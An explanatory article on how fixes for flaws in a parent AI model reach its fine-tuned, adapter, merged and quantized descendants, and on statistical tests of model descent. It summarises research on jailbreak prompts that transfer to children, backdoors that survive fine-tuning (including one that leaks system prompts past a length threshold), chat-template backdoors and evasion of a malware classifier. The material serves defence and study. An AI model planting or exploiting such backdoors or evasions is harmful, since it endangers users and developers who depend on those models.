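# Propagating patches to derived models after a flaw is found in the parent model

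## How a derived model depends on its parent

Patch propagation means getting a fix for a flaw in one AI model to the other models built from it. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) note in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that only a few organisations train large models from scratch, because doing so takes so many resources. Other developers start with a model that one of those organisations has released, called the parent model, and make a derived model, or child, from it. When someone finds a flaw in the parent, its children may have it too, and the parent's publisher may not know who runs them or that they exist.

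A model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine what the model computes. A large model has billions of them. Publishers upload the weights to a model registry, a public site such as Hugging Face where anyone can download them. A model becomes the child of another by taking over its weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of models on Hugging Face, counted a model as derived if its makers took another model's weights and then trained, quantized (compressed) or merged them. It did not count models that shared only an architecture or some code.

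### Ways of making a derived model

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. A developer downloads the parent, trains it further on new data, and saves a complete new set of weights. The new file holds its own version of each of the parent's numbers and needs no link back: if the parent disappeared from the registry, the child would run as before. The relation between the two is

$$C = P + D$$

where $P$ stands for the parent's weights, $C$ for the child's, and $D$ for the weight difference, which is what remains after subtracting one model's weights from the other's, number by number. The equation is true by definition. Its use is in separating what the child took over from what its developer added, because a good repair removes the flaw that came with $P$ and keeps what the developer achieved with $D$. Behaviour does not add up as neatly as weights do, though, and nobody can read off from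 $D$ which of the parent's behaviours it has cancelled.

To make an adapter, the developer freezes $P$ and trains a small set of extra weights to use alongside the parent. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common kind of adapter, the difference for each weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) writes this as $sBA$, where $s$ is a scaling number. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, but if $B$ is 4,096 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 4,096, the two together hold only 65,536. Adapter files are therefore small. Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* gives 6.3 megabytes for an adapter to a parent with 350 million weights.

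The adapter file does not contain the parent. An accompanying configuration file has fields for the parent's name and its revision, or exact version, though the revision field is empty in the examples in Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format*. When a user loads the adapter, the software reads the name, loads that parent and attaches the adapter to it, as Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* explains. Patching therefore looks easier for an adapter than for a full fine-tune, which contains its own copy of the parent. If the publisher replaces the parent's files under the same name, the next user to download the parent for that adapter gets the repaired version, unless the adapter's developer specified an older revision.

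The developer trained $D$ against the old $P$. Cesarano and Monperrus warn that an adapter needs the exact parent version it was trained on, that loading it on another version produces undefined behaviour, and that no software enforces the match. A patch could therefore remove the flaw but, without warning, make the adapter worse at its own task. A small change to $P$ will presumably do less harm than a large one, but somebody has to test the adapter on the patched parent.

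Developers can also turn the reference into a copy by adding the adapter's weights to the parent's and saving the sum, which runs a little faster. Hugging Face warns that users of the merged model can no longer unmerge the weights or switch the adapter off. Some adapters are partly copies from the start, because the developer fine-tuned a few whole layers and saved them with the adapter.

A frozen parent can be used without an adapter, purely to extract features. *Mudjacking* (Liu, Reiter and Gong, 2024) describes a parent that runs as a cloud service. A client sends it an image or a text, and the service returns a feature vector, a list of numbers that summarises the input. The client trains a small classifier on these vectors and never receives the parent's weights, but the classifier still inherits any flaws in the vectors. Liu and colleagues found that repairing the classifier alone was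 not enough, since the damage was already in its input. Repairing the parent can work, but the client may then have to retrain the classifier, because the repaired parent returns different vectors for the same inputs.

Merging combines the weights of several models, often by a weighted average and without further training. It works on models that share a parent; the experiments in *Model Merging* (2026) drew on 27 models, all fine-tuned from Mistral-7B. The notation gives a reason to worry about inherited flaws here. If two children of the same parent enter the average with shares $w_1$ and $w_2$ that sum to one, then

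$$w_1(P + D_1) + w_2(P + D_2) = P + w_1D_1 + w_2D_2.$$

Merging models derived from the same parent keeps the parent's weights in full but shrinks each child's own contribution. The arithmetic therefore suggests that a flaw from the parent is more likely to survive the merge than one that a single child's developer introduced.

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. With 4 bits, a stored weight can take only 16 values, and the software rounds each of the parent's weights to one of them. The result is a full copy, $C = Q(P)$, where $Q$ is the rounding and $D$ is only rounding error. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that publishers tend to release full-precision weights and leave quantization to community members, who upload the files under their own accounts. Cesarano and Monperrus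 add that users often still call such a copy by the parent's name, so two different sets of weights are taken for one model.

Developers combine these operations. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* describes models of the form $Q(P + sBA)$, which are rounded after the adapter is added. In *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026), the developers merged one adapter after another into a 4-bit parent and reported a rounding error of about 0.1 to 0.3 per cent per cycle. They also found that comparing the 4-bit parent directly with the 16-bit merged model was uninformative because the formats differed. Computing $D$ for a real child requires the right version of the parent in a comparable format.

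In distillation, a developer trains a new, usually smaller model (the student) to imitate the outputs of an existing model (the teacher). The student gets none of the teacher's weights, so it is not a derived model under the weights-based definition. If the two have different numbers of weights, the teacher's cannot be subtracted from the student's. The student may still pick up a flaw that shows in the teacher's outputs, so Cesarano and Monperrus count the teacher among its parents. But a weight patch for the teacher will not fit the student, so the student's owner would have to repeat the distillation from a repaired teacher.

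### Why software is easier to patch

Many programs can load the same library of code when they start. If the library has a security flaw, its maintainers fix it once. An efficient update system can then deliver the fixed library to users in less than 24 hours, according to *Bundled dependencies*, a guide from the Gentoo Linux project. If a program carries its own copy of the library instead, its users stay exposed until the program's developers notice the flaw, update their copy and issue a new release.

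For this reason Debian, another version of Linux, tells its packagers to use the shared library instead of an embedded copy. According to its *embedded-library* warning, embedded copies create extra work for the security team, which must fix every copy or trigger a rebuild of every affected program.

A fully fine-tuned model resembles the worst case on Gentoo's list, a private copy that someone has edited. Gentoo's packagers have to ask of any bundled library, "Which version is it? Has it been modified?" A fine-tuned model has always been modified, possibly in billions of places, with no text explaining the changes. Debian can rebuild a program with a corrected library. The equivalent for a model is to fine-tune the corrected parent again, which requires the child's training data. Even then, Cesarano and Monperrus point out, two runs of the same training procedure produce different weights,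 so the owner has to evaluate a new model rather than the old one with the flaw removed.

Software also has better records of dependencies than models do. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Hu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) could trace flaws in the transformers library to more than 1,300 other packages because packages declare what they depend on. Model registries keep weaker records. On Hugging Face, a publisher can name the parent in a `base_model` field, and the site labels the relation as adapter, merge, quantized or finetune (Hugging Face, *Model Cards*). The publisher of an outdated model can also fill in a `new_version` field, which adds a link to the successor on the model's page but doesn't update existing copies.

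### Where a flaw can sit

Some flaws are in the weights, such as backdoors and susceptibility to adversarial inputs. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Adversarial inputs are texts or images that an attacker has tuned to make the model misbehave. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites a finding by Tan and colleagues that adversarial prompts tuned on a parent work better on its fine-tuned children than prompts tuned on unrelated models do. Flaws in the weights pass from parent to child and not the other way, because the child's training starts from the parent's weights.

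A patch for this kind of flaw is a change to the weights. Liu and colleagues set three goals for it: the patched model should correctly handle the reported bad input, correctly handle other inputs with the same trigger, and give nearly the same output as before on everything else. The last goal matters especially to the owners of adapters and classifiers, because they built on the parent's old outputs.

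Other flaws are in the file format. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has by default stored weights in Python's pickle format. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that loading a pickle file can run code hidden in it, even if the weights themselves are sound. The remedy is to save the same weights in a safer format such as safetensors, which PyTorch's *Safetensors* describes as a header and raw data with no executable content. Hugging Face's *Convert weights to safetensors* offers a tool for the conversion. A child model doesn't inherit the hidden code if its developer loaded the parent from a pickle file but saved the child as safetensors, though the code may already have run on the developer's machine.

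A third group of flaws is in the parts that come with the weights. The tokenizer cuts text into the pieces the model processes. The chat template is a short program that arranges a conversation in the format the model learned in training. GGUF, a common format for quantized models, packs the weights, tokenizer settings and template into a single file. Fogel and colleagues showed that changing the template can alter a model's behaviour even when the weights stay the same, so comparing weights would not reveal the problem, and patching them would not fix it.

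Correcting a template takes a small edit, but someone has to make it in every copy. In the Hugging Face discussion *Update chat templates*, CISCai offered the publisher of a set of GGUF files a script that inserts a new template without quantizing the model again. The publisher no longer had the server rented for the original job and would have had to download, edit and upload every file. A participant who took over the work found it quicker to quantize everything again than to download the existing files. According to a change record at the security company Palo Alto Networks, the publisher of a quantized copy of Google's Gemma 4 also added Google's template update separately, on 18 July 2026.

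### The four tasks of propagation

Carrying a patch from a parent model to its children involves finding them, testing each for the flaw, making a fix that keeps the child's own training, delivering the fix, and checking it in place. An invented case shows how much this work varies from child to child. A company publishes a model, Heron, and later discovers a backdoor in its weights that makes it write insecure code when a prompt contains a certain odd phrase. Three children are in circulation. A law firm has published an adapter for drafting contracts, a hospital supplier has released a full fine-tune called Clinic, and a volunteer has uploaded a 4-bit copy.

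The company searches the registry for models whose `base_model` field contains Heron. It finds the volunteer's copy and the adapter, whose configuration file also contains Heron's name. Clinic does not appear because the hospital supplier left the field blank. Only a provenance test, a statistical test of whether one model descends from another, can connect it to Heron. The company cannot find copies that people never uploaded. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a real search that failed because records were missing. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified over a thousand instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. It recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible, but no software connected the dataset to those models.

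Next the company sends each child a batch of prompts containing the phrase and records the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the insecure code. It has to test the adapter together with Heron, since the adapter does nothing alone. The 4-bit copy very probably has the backdoor, because it differs from Heron only by rounding. Clinic is harder to predict. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) proves that when a developer builds a statistical constraint into a parent, a fine-tuned child does not necessarily keep it and can even reverse it. That result concerns a deliberate design choice rather than a backdoor, but it is reason enough to test whether a child has the backdoor instead of inferring it from the child's parent.

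The company then repairs Heron, replacing $P$ with $P + F$, where $F$ is the change that removes the backdoor. The volunteer's copy has no training of its own, so it can be replaced by quantizing the repaired Heron. The law firm can try its adapter on the repaired Heron and retrain it if the contracts get worse. For Clinic, the cleanest fix is to repeat the fine-tuning from the repaired parent, but the company does not have the clinical data. The company could offer the supplier $F$ to add to Clinic's weights, giving $P + F + D$, or the supplier could train the backdoor out of Clinic directly.

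Delivering the repair depends on people the company does not employ. If the company replaces Heron's files under the old name, users who download Heron again for the adapter receive the repair, unless the law firm pinned the adapter to the old revision. If it publishes the repaired model under a new name, the adapter keeps loading the flawed one until the firm edits the adapter's configuration file. The volunteer and the hospital supplier must each issue a new release, and everyone who downloaded the earlier files must download the new ones. The final check has to run on those delivered files, using both the trigger phrase and the child's own task. Where $F$ changes a weight by less than the gap between two 4-bit values, rounding may give the same 4-bit value as before, so a repaired Heron can pass the test while the 4-bit copy made from it fails.

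## Controlled experiments on which flaws survive fine-tuning

Researchers can test whether a flaw passes from parent to child by making the child themselves. They start with a parent whose weakness they have measured or planted, fine-tune it on ordinary data, and measure the weakness again. They therefore know what the parent was like and how the child was trained, which an investigator often has to guess when someone else published the child. Most of the experiments below concern two flaws in the weights, backdoors and susceptibility to adversarial prompts, which fine-tuning affects differently.

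### Adversarial prompts

Tan, Yu and Sakuma (2025), in *One Leak Away*, started with eight parent chat models that normally refuse harmful requests. The models came from the Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen, Gemma and Baichuan families and had roughly 7 to 13 billion weights each. The researchers made five children from each parent by full fine-tuning, each on a different public dataset: two of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of school mathematics. Each child went through its dataset once at a low learning rate, so each training step changed the weights only a little. The researchers then used only the parent to prepare adversarial prompts for 100 harmful requests, and tried those prompts on the children.

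They measured the transfer success rate:

$$\text{TSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(P, x_i)\, J(C, x_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of prompts, $x_i$ is one of them, and $J$ is 1 if a judge (another language model) labels the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. The product is 1 only when the prompt works on both the parent $P$ and the child $C$. If 80 of 100 prompts work on the parent, 75 work on the child and 65 work on both, the rate is 65 per cent. The rate excludes prompts that work only on the child, which is sensible because fine-tuning may have introduced those weaknesses. To check the judge, two people read 50 answers it had labelled harmful. They found 37 fully harmful, 13 partly harmful and none gibberish.

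With a standard attack method, prompts made on a child's own parent had average transfer success rates between 9.4 and 39.6 per cent, depending on the parent. With a stronger method that Tan and colleagues developed, the range was 62.6 to 89.0 per cent. The children were the same, so part of the difference comes from how well the prompts worked on the parents. On Llama-2-7b, the standard method succeeded on the parent for 45 per cent of requests and on both parent and child for 24.4 per cent, so a little over half of the working prompts carried over. The stronger method succeeded on the parent for 87 per cent and on both for 69.6 per cent, so four in five carried over. Across all eight parents, the share that carried over with the stronger method ranged from about 67 per cent (Gemma) to 89 per cent (DeepSeek). This share is probably the better measure of inheritance, since it leaves out prompts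 that never worked on the parent.

When the researchers sent the harmful requests without adversarial text, both the parent and derived models complied with almost none of them. The derived models' refusals had therefore not simply broken, a separate problem that fine-tuning can cause.

Some prompts work on many unrelated models, so a high transfer success rate alone does not show that a child model got its weakness from its parent. Testing this requires comparing prompts made on the child's own parent with prompts made on other models. One set of prompts, made on Llama-2-7b and on Vicuna (itself a fine-tune of Llama 2), succeeded 40.2 per cent of the time on Llama-2-7b's children but only 0.6 to 21.8 per cent of the time on the children of the other parents. On a second collection of harmful requests, the same method succeeded 38.4 per cent of the time on the children of Llama-2-7b and 1.2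 per cent of the time on those of Llama-2-13b. The two Llamas have the same developer and name but separately trained weights, so the weakness seems to be inherited through the weights.

The stronger method gives less consistent evidence. In the first version of the paper, prompts made on five other models had transfer success rates of 0 to 4 per cent on Llama-2-7b's children, against 54 to 69 per cent for prompts made on Llama-2-7b itself. A later version, which uses a different search procedure and compares all eight parents, reports rates above 60 per cent for many unrelated pairs. Prompts made on a child's own parent still usually worked best, with one exception, where prompts made on Qwen-7b worked better on DeepSeek-7b's children than on Qwen-7b's own. Much of a child's weakness to strong enough prompts is therefore common to chat models in general, and only the margin between related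 and unrelated parents is evidence of inheritance. A patch that fixed a weakness specific to the parent might leave the children open to prompts made on other models.

Tan and colleagues also tried other ways of making a child model, using one of the general instruction datasets. The table gives the lowest and highest transfer success rates across the eight parents.

| Kind of child | Transfer success rate (%) |
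|---|---|
| Full fine-tune, 16-bit | 62–83 |
| Full fine-tune, run at 4 bits | 57–82 |
| Adapter on a frozen parent | 66–85 |
| Full fine-tune, then training on human preferences | 54–76 |

Quantization made little difference. Training on human preferences, which developers use to make models more helpful and safer, lowered the rate for every parent, but by at most about 15 percentage points. For two parents with 70 billion weights each, the rates were 52 to 64 per cent. The researchers made those children only with adapters, which leave all the parent's weights in place, so they do not claim that the result would hold for full fine-tuning at that size.

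Tan and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to predict whether a prompt that worked on the parent would also work on a child. Its input was the parent's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes a prompt. They used some of the parent's children to label the prompts and others to test the predictions. In the deeper layers, the classifier was right about 75 per cent of the time or more. A publisher with many reported prompts could use such a classifier to decide which to try first on newly found children. It would still need to run the trials, because the prediction may be wrong for one prompt in four.

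### A defence that the child's developer has to apply

Adding examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data, a common precaution, did not do much. It lowered the average rate from 69.6 to 66.6 per cent for Llama-2-7b's children and from 67.2 to 51.6 per cent for Gemma's. Tan and colleagues propose a different defence, PGP-Guard, in which the child's developer rearranges and rescales the parent's weights before fine-tuning, following a secret key. The rearrangement leaves the parent's outputs as they were. In a simple two-layer block, for example,

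$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x) = (W_2 \Pi^{\top})\,\sigma(\Pi W_1 x)$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are weight matrices, $\sigma$ is a function that acts on each unit separately, and $\Pi$ shuffles the order of the units. The shuffle in the first layer cancels the one in the second.

When the researchers fine-tuned children from rearranged parents, average transfer success rates were between 16.4 and 33.8 per cent, compared with between 62.6 and 89.0 per cent without rearrangement. This protection had little effect on ordinary performance. On school mathematics, a protected child of Llama-2-7b scored 29.3 per cent and an unprotected one 28.3. On one programming dataset, the share of answers that were valid Python fell from 83.1 to 80.0 per cent.

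The defence has to be applied before fine-tuning, so it cannot protect children that already exist. It also depends on keeping the child's weights private, because, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge, someone who had them could in principle work out an approximate key. Guessing keys at random had limited success, with the best of ten guesses giving an average rate of 29.9 per cent across three parents. PGP-Guard may therefore suit a company that offers its child as an online service, but is unlikely to suit one that uploads it to a registry.

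The rearranged parent is mathematically guaranteed to give the same output as the original for every input, so any prompt that works on the original also works on it. Any protection must therefore come from the fine-tuning, and a volunteer who only quantized the rearranged parent would gain none. The rearrangement would also complicate patching. If the parent's publisher later offered a weight change $F$, its entries would not line up with the child's weights, so the child's developer would first have to apply the secret key to $F$.

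### Backdoors

A backdoor gives a cleaner test of inheritance than a weakness to adversarial prompts, which many models may share. An unrelated model is very unlikely to respond to an arbitrary trigger an experimenter chose, so if a derived model responds to that trigger, it almost certainly inherited the backdoor from its parent.

Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, planted backdoors in three small models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. The models' task was to judge whether a text expressed positive or negative sentiment, and the backdoor was meant to make them reply that they could not answer when the trigger was present. The researchers then fine-tuned each model twice on clean data. The first round used examples of the sentiment task, as a cautious user might do to remove a suspected backdoor. The second used programming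 and mathematics problems, mixed with some of the sentiment examples so that the model would not forget the old task.

They compared four backdoors. BadNet came from poisoned training examples, and BadNet-CE was a variant with a more effective trigger. BadEdit changed the weights directly. The researchers designed the fourth, P-Trojan, to survive later training. These are the attack success rates, in per cent, for the two larger models:

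| Model | Backdoor | At release | After clean sentiment data | After new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | BadNet | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | BadNet-CE | 100 | 4 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | BadEdit | 53 | 54 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | P-Trojan | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | BadNet | 87 | 4 | 2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | BadNet-CE | 100 | 77 | 29 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | BadEdit | 49 | 53 | 55 |
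| Llama-3.2-1B | P-Trojan | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Cui and colleagues define persistence as the attack success rate after fine-tuning divided by the rate at release. In their introduction, they report a loss of 50 to 70 per cent for representative backdoors after several rounds, but their detailed results vary more widely. BadNet and BadNet-CE lost between 71 and 100 per cent of their original success across the three models, while BadEdit lost at most 26 per cent. BadEdit was weak to begin with, though, and never worked on more than 69 per cent of attempts. P-Trojan kept 99 to 100 per cent of its original success. Whether ordinary fine-tuning removes a backdoor thus depends heavily on the type of backdoor, and a publisher who finds one in a parent model may not know how the attacker planted it.

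In the Qwen model, BadNet-CE worked on only 4 per cent of attempts after the first round, and a tester might have concluded that it was gone. After the model was trained on new tasks, the rate rose to 17 per cent. One case doesn't establish a pattern, but it is a reason to test a derived model again whenever its owner trains it further.

The owner's training method also affects whether the backdoor survives. When the researchers left the old sentiment examples out of the second round, P-Trojan's success rate on the Qwen model fell to 67 per cent, and the model's accuracy on the sentiment task fell to about 81 per cent. When they included the old examples, the success rate returned to 100 per cent and accuracy rose to about 88. Freezing part of the weights kept the success rate at 100 per cent and accuracy at about 95, but made the model much worse at learning to program. Developers have good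 reason to use methods that help the child keep the parent's skills, but these methods also helped it keep the backdoor.

A backdoor can also survive in a child whose task is unrelated to it. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors triggered by the length of the input instead of any word in it. One of these makes a model print its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions, once the input passes a certain length. The researchers planted this backdoor with programming data, and the leak rate reached 100 per cent a few tokens (word pieces) past the threshold. After they fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic, the child still leaked its instructions in about 40 per cent of attempts.

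The backdoored child's accuracy at sorting news was 91.55 per cent, against 91.68 per cent for a child of a clean parent, so an owner who checked only that task would have seen nothing wrong. Wen and colleagues report this for a single pair of tasks, so the 40 per cent is an example, not a typical rate. Backdoored children sometimes perform noticeably worse than clean ones. In the experiments of Cui and colleagues, the Qwen model with P-Trojan scored 41 per cent on mathematics after the second round, while a clean model with the same training scored 58.9 per cent. But an owner seldom has an equivalent clean model for comparison, and would probably blame the training data for the low score.

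General-purpose detectors did poorly on the length trigger. Wen and colleagues tried three of them on backdoored models:

- A filter that deletes unusual words left attack success at 90.5 per cent even on its most aggressive setting, and the small drop came from making the inputs shorter.
- A scanner that looks for suspicious outputs did not flag the backdoored models.
- A method that mixes extra text into the input worked only when the extra text happened to push the input over the length threshold.

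The researchers point out that a tester who knew to vary the length could easily find the backdoor. The detectors failed because nobody had built them to look for it.

### A flaw that the fine-tuning added

Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct is a cybersecurity model descended from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) studied how it decides whether scripts in PowerShell, a language for automating tasks on Windows, are malicious. The study compared it with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's own chat version. On 74 matched pairs of malicious and harmless scripts, Foundation-Sec was right every time and Llama 95.3 per cent of the time, so the fine-tuning had worked by the usual standard of accuracy.

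Fetterman then rewrote malicious scripts that the classifier had caught, without changing what they did. Some rewrites used a command's official short name, for example, and others changed its capital letters, which PowerShell ignores. Foundation-Sec missed 6 of 44 scripts in one group of rewrites, 4 of 46 in another and 9 of 63 in a third. Llama missed none of the 153. The misses came from a few techniques, some of which worked on all four scripts they were tried on. Fetterman warns that the groups are too small and targeted to estimate how often real malware would go undetected.

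To find where the model made the decision, Fetterman interfered with individual attention heads, the components that gather information from earlier in the text. Overwriting the activity of four heads in one layer cut Foundation-Sec's average margin in favour of "malicious" by about 81 per cent and reversed its verdict on 87 of 293 pairs. Llama used the same layer for the same purpose, and the same head at the start of the route to the verdict, but it used more heads overall. Fetterman concludes that Foundation-Sec inherited this route from Llama. Fine-tuning then concentrated the route in fewer heads and tied the verdict to the standard spelling of particular commands.

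In the misses that Fetterman traced, the heads that Foundation-Sec inherited from Llama for recognising malicious scripts still signalled that the script was malicious, but computation just after them, which fine-tuning had altered, reversed the signal. In the notation $C = P + D$, the fault depends on $D$, the part that Foundation-Sec's developers added. If an inherited flaw is a weakness that the child has because the parent had it, this is not an inherited flaw, and on this evidence Llama has no corresponding fault for Meta to patch.

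Fetterman treats Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the base model, but also describes Foundation-Sec as plain Llama 3.1 8B trained further on cybersecurity texts and then on instructions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also derives from plain Llama 3.1 8B, so the clean record on rewritten scripts belongs to a sibling of Foundation-Sec, not to its parent. The shared route very likely comes from the common parent. It is reasonable to infer that the parent lacked the flaw, but the comparison with a sibling does not prove it.

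Comparing the related models still helped find the weak spot. Fetterman blanked out a suspicious command in each malicious script and measured how the two models' confidence changed. Blanking out one command that downloads files lowered Llama's confidence that the script was malicious, as expected, but raised Foundation-Sec's. Using the short name for this same command got past Foundation-Sec every time. The check needs only ordinary scripts, with no rewritten versions, and access to both models' internals. Developers can use it to choose which commands to test, but not to predict which scripts will evade detection.

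### Descent and inheritance

A child model's flaw is inherited if the same fine-tuning, starting from a parent without the flaw, would have produced a child without it. Descent alone doesn't establish this, because it shows only where the child's weights came from. In the experiments, the Qwen child of a parent backdoored with BadNet had lost the backdoor completely. Prompts made on Qwen-7b worked against DeepSeek-7b's children, which do not descend from Qwen-7b. Foundation-Sec descends from Llama but has a flaw that its fine-tuning seems to have introduced. A publisher can therefore use a provenance test to choose which models to examine, but not to determine which of them need the patch.

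The evidence so far suggests that fine-tuned models often inherit their parent's flaws, usually in part, and that how much survives depends on the flaw. The experiments cannot show how many deployed models are affected, because the researchers chose the parents, planted the backdoors and trained the children themselves, mostly with short runs on a few well-known datasets. Tan and colleagues varied the learning rate and the number of passes through the data and found little effect, but only for one parent and one dataset. The developers whose models fill the registries may train for much longer, merge several models or fine-tune a model that has already been fine-tuned. A transfer success rate of 70 per cent means that 70 per cent of the prompts worked on both models, not that 70 per cent of the parent's children are vulnerable. Under these conditions, nearly all of the children might be vulnerable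 to some prompt.

Nor can a publisher work out the answer for a particular child from the outside. The difference between 67 and 100 per cent for P-Trojan came from whether the developer had mixed in some old training examples, which a model's page on a registry may well not mention. The publisher or the child's owner has to try the flaw on the child itself, and has to try it often enough. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $s$, the chance that $n$ attempts all fail, and the tester wrongly clears the child, is

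$$(1 - s)^n.$$

If the trigger works 40 per cent of the time, as Wen and colleagues measured, six attempts bring the chance of missing the backdoor below 5 per cent. At the 2 per cent rate that remained for BadNet in the Llama model, it takes 149. These figures assume that the tester uses the right trigger. A tester who does not know it can send the child model thousands of ordinary prompts and get only ordinary answers, so a publisher who wants other people to test their own models has to tell them the trigger or run the tests for them.

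## Statistical tests of whether one model descends from another

In the Heron example, the registry page for Clinic, the hospital supplier's model, lists no parent, so the publisher needs a provenance test to link Clinic to Heron. Which tests it can use depends on its access to Clinic. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes methods that need only the model's answers to queries, methods that run the model and read its internal activity, and methods that work directly on the weights. The publisher could use any of these because Clinic's weights are public. If the supplier offered Clinic only as an online service, the publisher would have to rely on queries.

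### The logic of the test

A tester begins by supposing that the two models are unrelated, meaning that each started from its own random weights and went through its own training. This is the null hypothesis. The tester then measures how similar the models are and works out how often unrelated models would be at least that similar by chance. The resulting probability is the p-value. One way to get it is to make $T$ altered copies of one model, each of which would have been just as likely as the original if the null hypothesis were true. If $k$ of the copies are at least as similar to the suspect as the original is, then

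$$p = \frac{k+1}{T+1}.$$

With 99 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01.

The tester declares a match when the p-value falls below a chosen threshold. If the p-values are exact, the threshold is also the false-positive rate, so a tester who uses 0.01 will flag 1 per cent of unrelated models. A stricter threshold flags fewer unrelated models but misses more descendants. Many methods produce only a similarity score, so the tester has to set the cut-off by trying the method on models known to be unrelated. The false-positive rate is then an estimate, and it is unreliable if the sample of models is small or unrepresentative.

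### Comparing weights

In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) devised a test that compares two models' weights and gives exact p-values. Like PGP-Guard, the defence described earlier, it relies on the fact that reordering the hidden units in a layer doesn't change the model's output. Random starting weights make every order equally likely, and the usual training methods treat a unit the same way whatever its position. Unit 17 of one model is therefore no more likely to resemble unit 17 of an unrelated model than any other unit in that layer. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but keeps their order, so unit 17 of a child model still resembles unit 17 of its parent.

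The test goes as follows:

1. Take the same weight matrix from the same layer of both models. Each row belongs to one hidden unit.
2. Compute the cosine similarity (a measure of whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction) between every row of one matrix and every row of the other.
3. Pair the rows one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the positions of the paired units. It is 1 if every unit pairs with the unit in the same position, and close to 0 if the pairing is scrambled.
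5. Convert the correlation into a p-value. For unrelated models every pairing is equally likely, so a standard formula does this without any altered copies.
6. Combine the p-values from all the layers into one.

The guarantee against false positives holds whatever data the models were trained on. It requires nothing of the suspect model's developer, only that the publisher trained its own model in the usual way.

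Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 public models with the same architecture as Llama 7B. These form 210 pairs, and for all 69 related pairs the p-value was too small for the computer to represent (below about $10^{-308}$). One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens after Llama 2, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. The test also matched Vicuna 1.5 to Llama 2 but did not match Vicuna 1.1 to it, since Vicuna 1.1 has a different parent. It confirmed that the larger Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Llama 2 70B.

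To check for false positives, the researchers trained two models on the same data with the same method, changing only the random starting weights and the data order. The exact tests gave no low p-values for this pair. By the same reasoning, a student distilled from a teacher counts as unrelated if it started from its own random weights, however closely it imitates the teacher.

The exact test needs two models of the same shape, and an owner can defeat it by shuffling the hidden units. A developer who used PGP-Guard could unintentionally hide a derived model from this test. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version to handle shuffling. In many language models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, and anyone shuffling one set must shuffle the other the same way to keep the output unchanged. The second version pairs the two models' hidden units twice, once using each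 set of weights, and checks whether the pairings agree. If the models are related, the pairings agree regardless of how the units were shuffled.

Nobody has proved that the second version's p-values are exact, but on the 141 unrelated pairs they were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as exact ones would be. On the related pairs they were close to zero. The researchers also replaced blocks of Vicuna 1.5, one at a time, with new blocks trained from scratch to imitate the old ones, and the test still matched the model to Llama 2. The test also works across architectures. For each layer of the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, it identified which layer of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had used to initialize it. Matching layers this way would help a publisher whose patch is confined to a few layers, because a child model that never received those layers does not need the patch.

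Other methods that use weights or internal activity give similarity scores. *AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares how two models distribute attention over 60 pairs of slightly different prompts, and reports scores above 0.98 for related models and below 0.22 for unrelated families. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tested several methods on pruned versions of Llama 2 7B, from which developers had removed parts of the network. Even the scores from REEF and CREF, the better earlier methods, varied considerably between versions. *FNF* (2026) reports that existing methods mostly overlook child models that a developer has enlarged with new layers and trained further.

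Two models can also score high when neither descends from the other. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) compared over 110 pairs of models and criticised three earlier weight-based methods because they could not reliably distinguish same-series pairs, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, from unrelated pairs. Their own score places same-series pairs between unrelated models and models with a shared base. An in-between score helps identify who made a model, but a publisher with a patch should not treat it as a match, because separately trained sizes of a model share no weights.

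Even a certain match does not show which model, if either, descends from the other. Zhu and colleagues count two children of the same parent as related, so a match between Heron and Clinic could mean that both descend from an older model. In that case Clinic might have the older model's flaws, but not a backdoor that entered Heron's weights later.

### Using the order of the parent's training data

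When the publisher cannot access the suspect model's weights, it can look for traces of the order in which the parent saw its training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) relies on the observation that language models memorise passages from late in training slightly better than earlier ones. (A palimpsest is a parchment that has been scraped and written over, with traces of the old text still visible.) Developers usually shuffle their training data at random, so an unrelated model would reflect the parent's order only by chance, even if its developer used the same passages.

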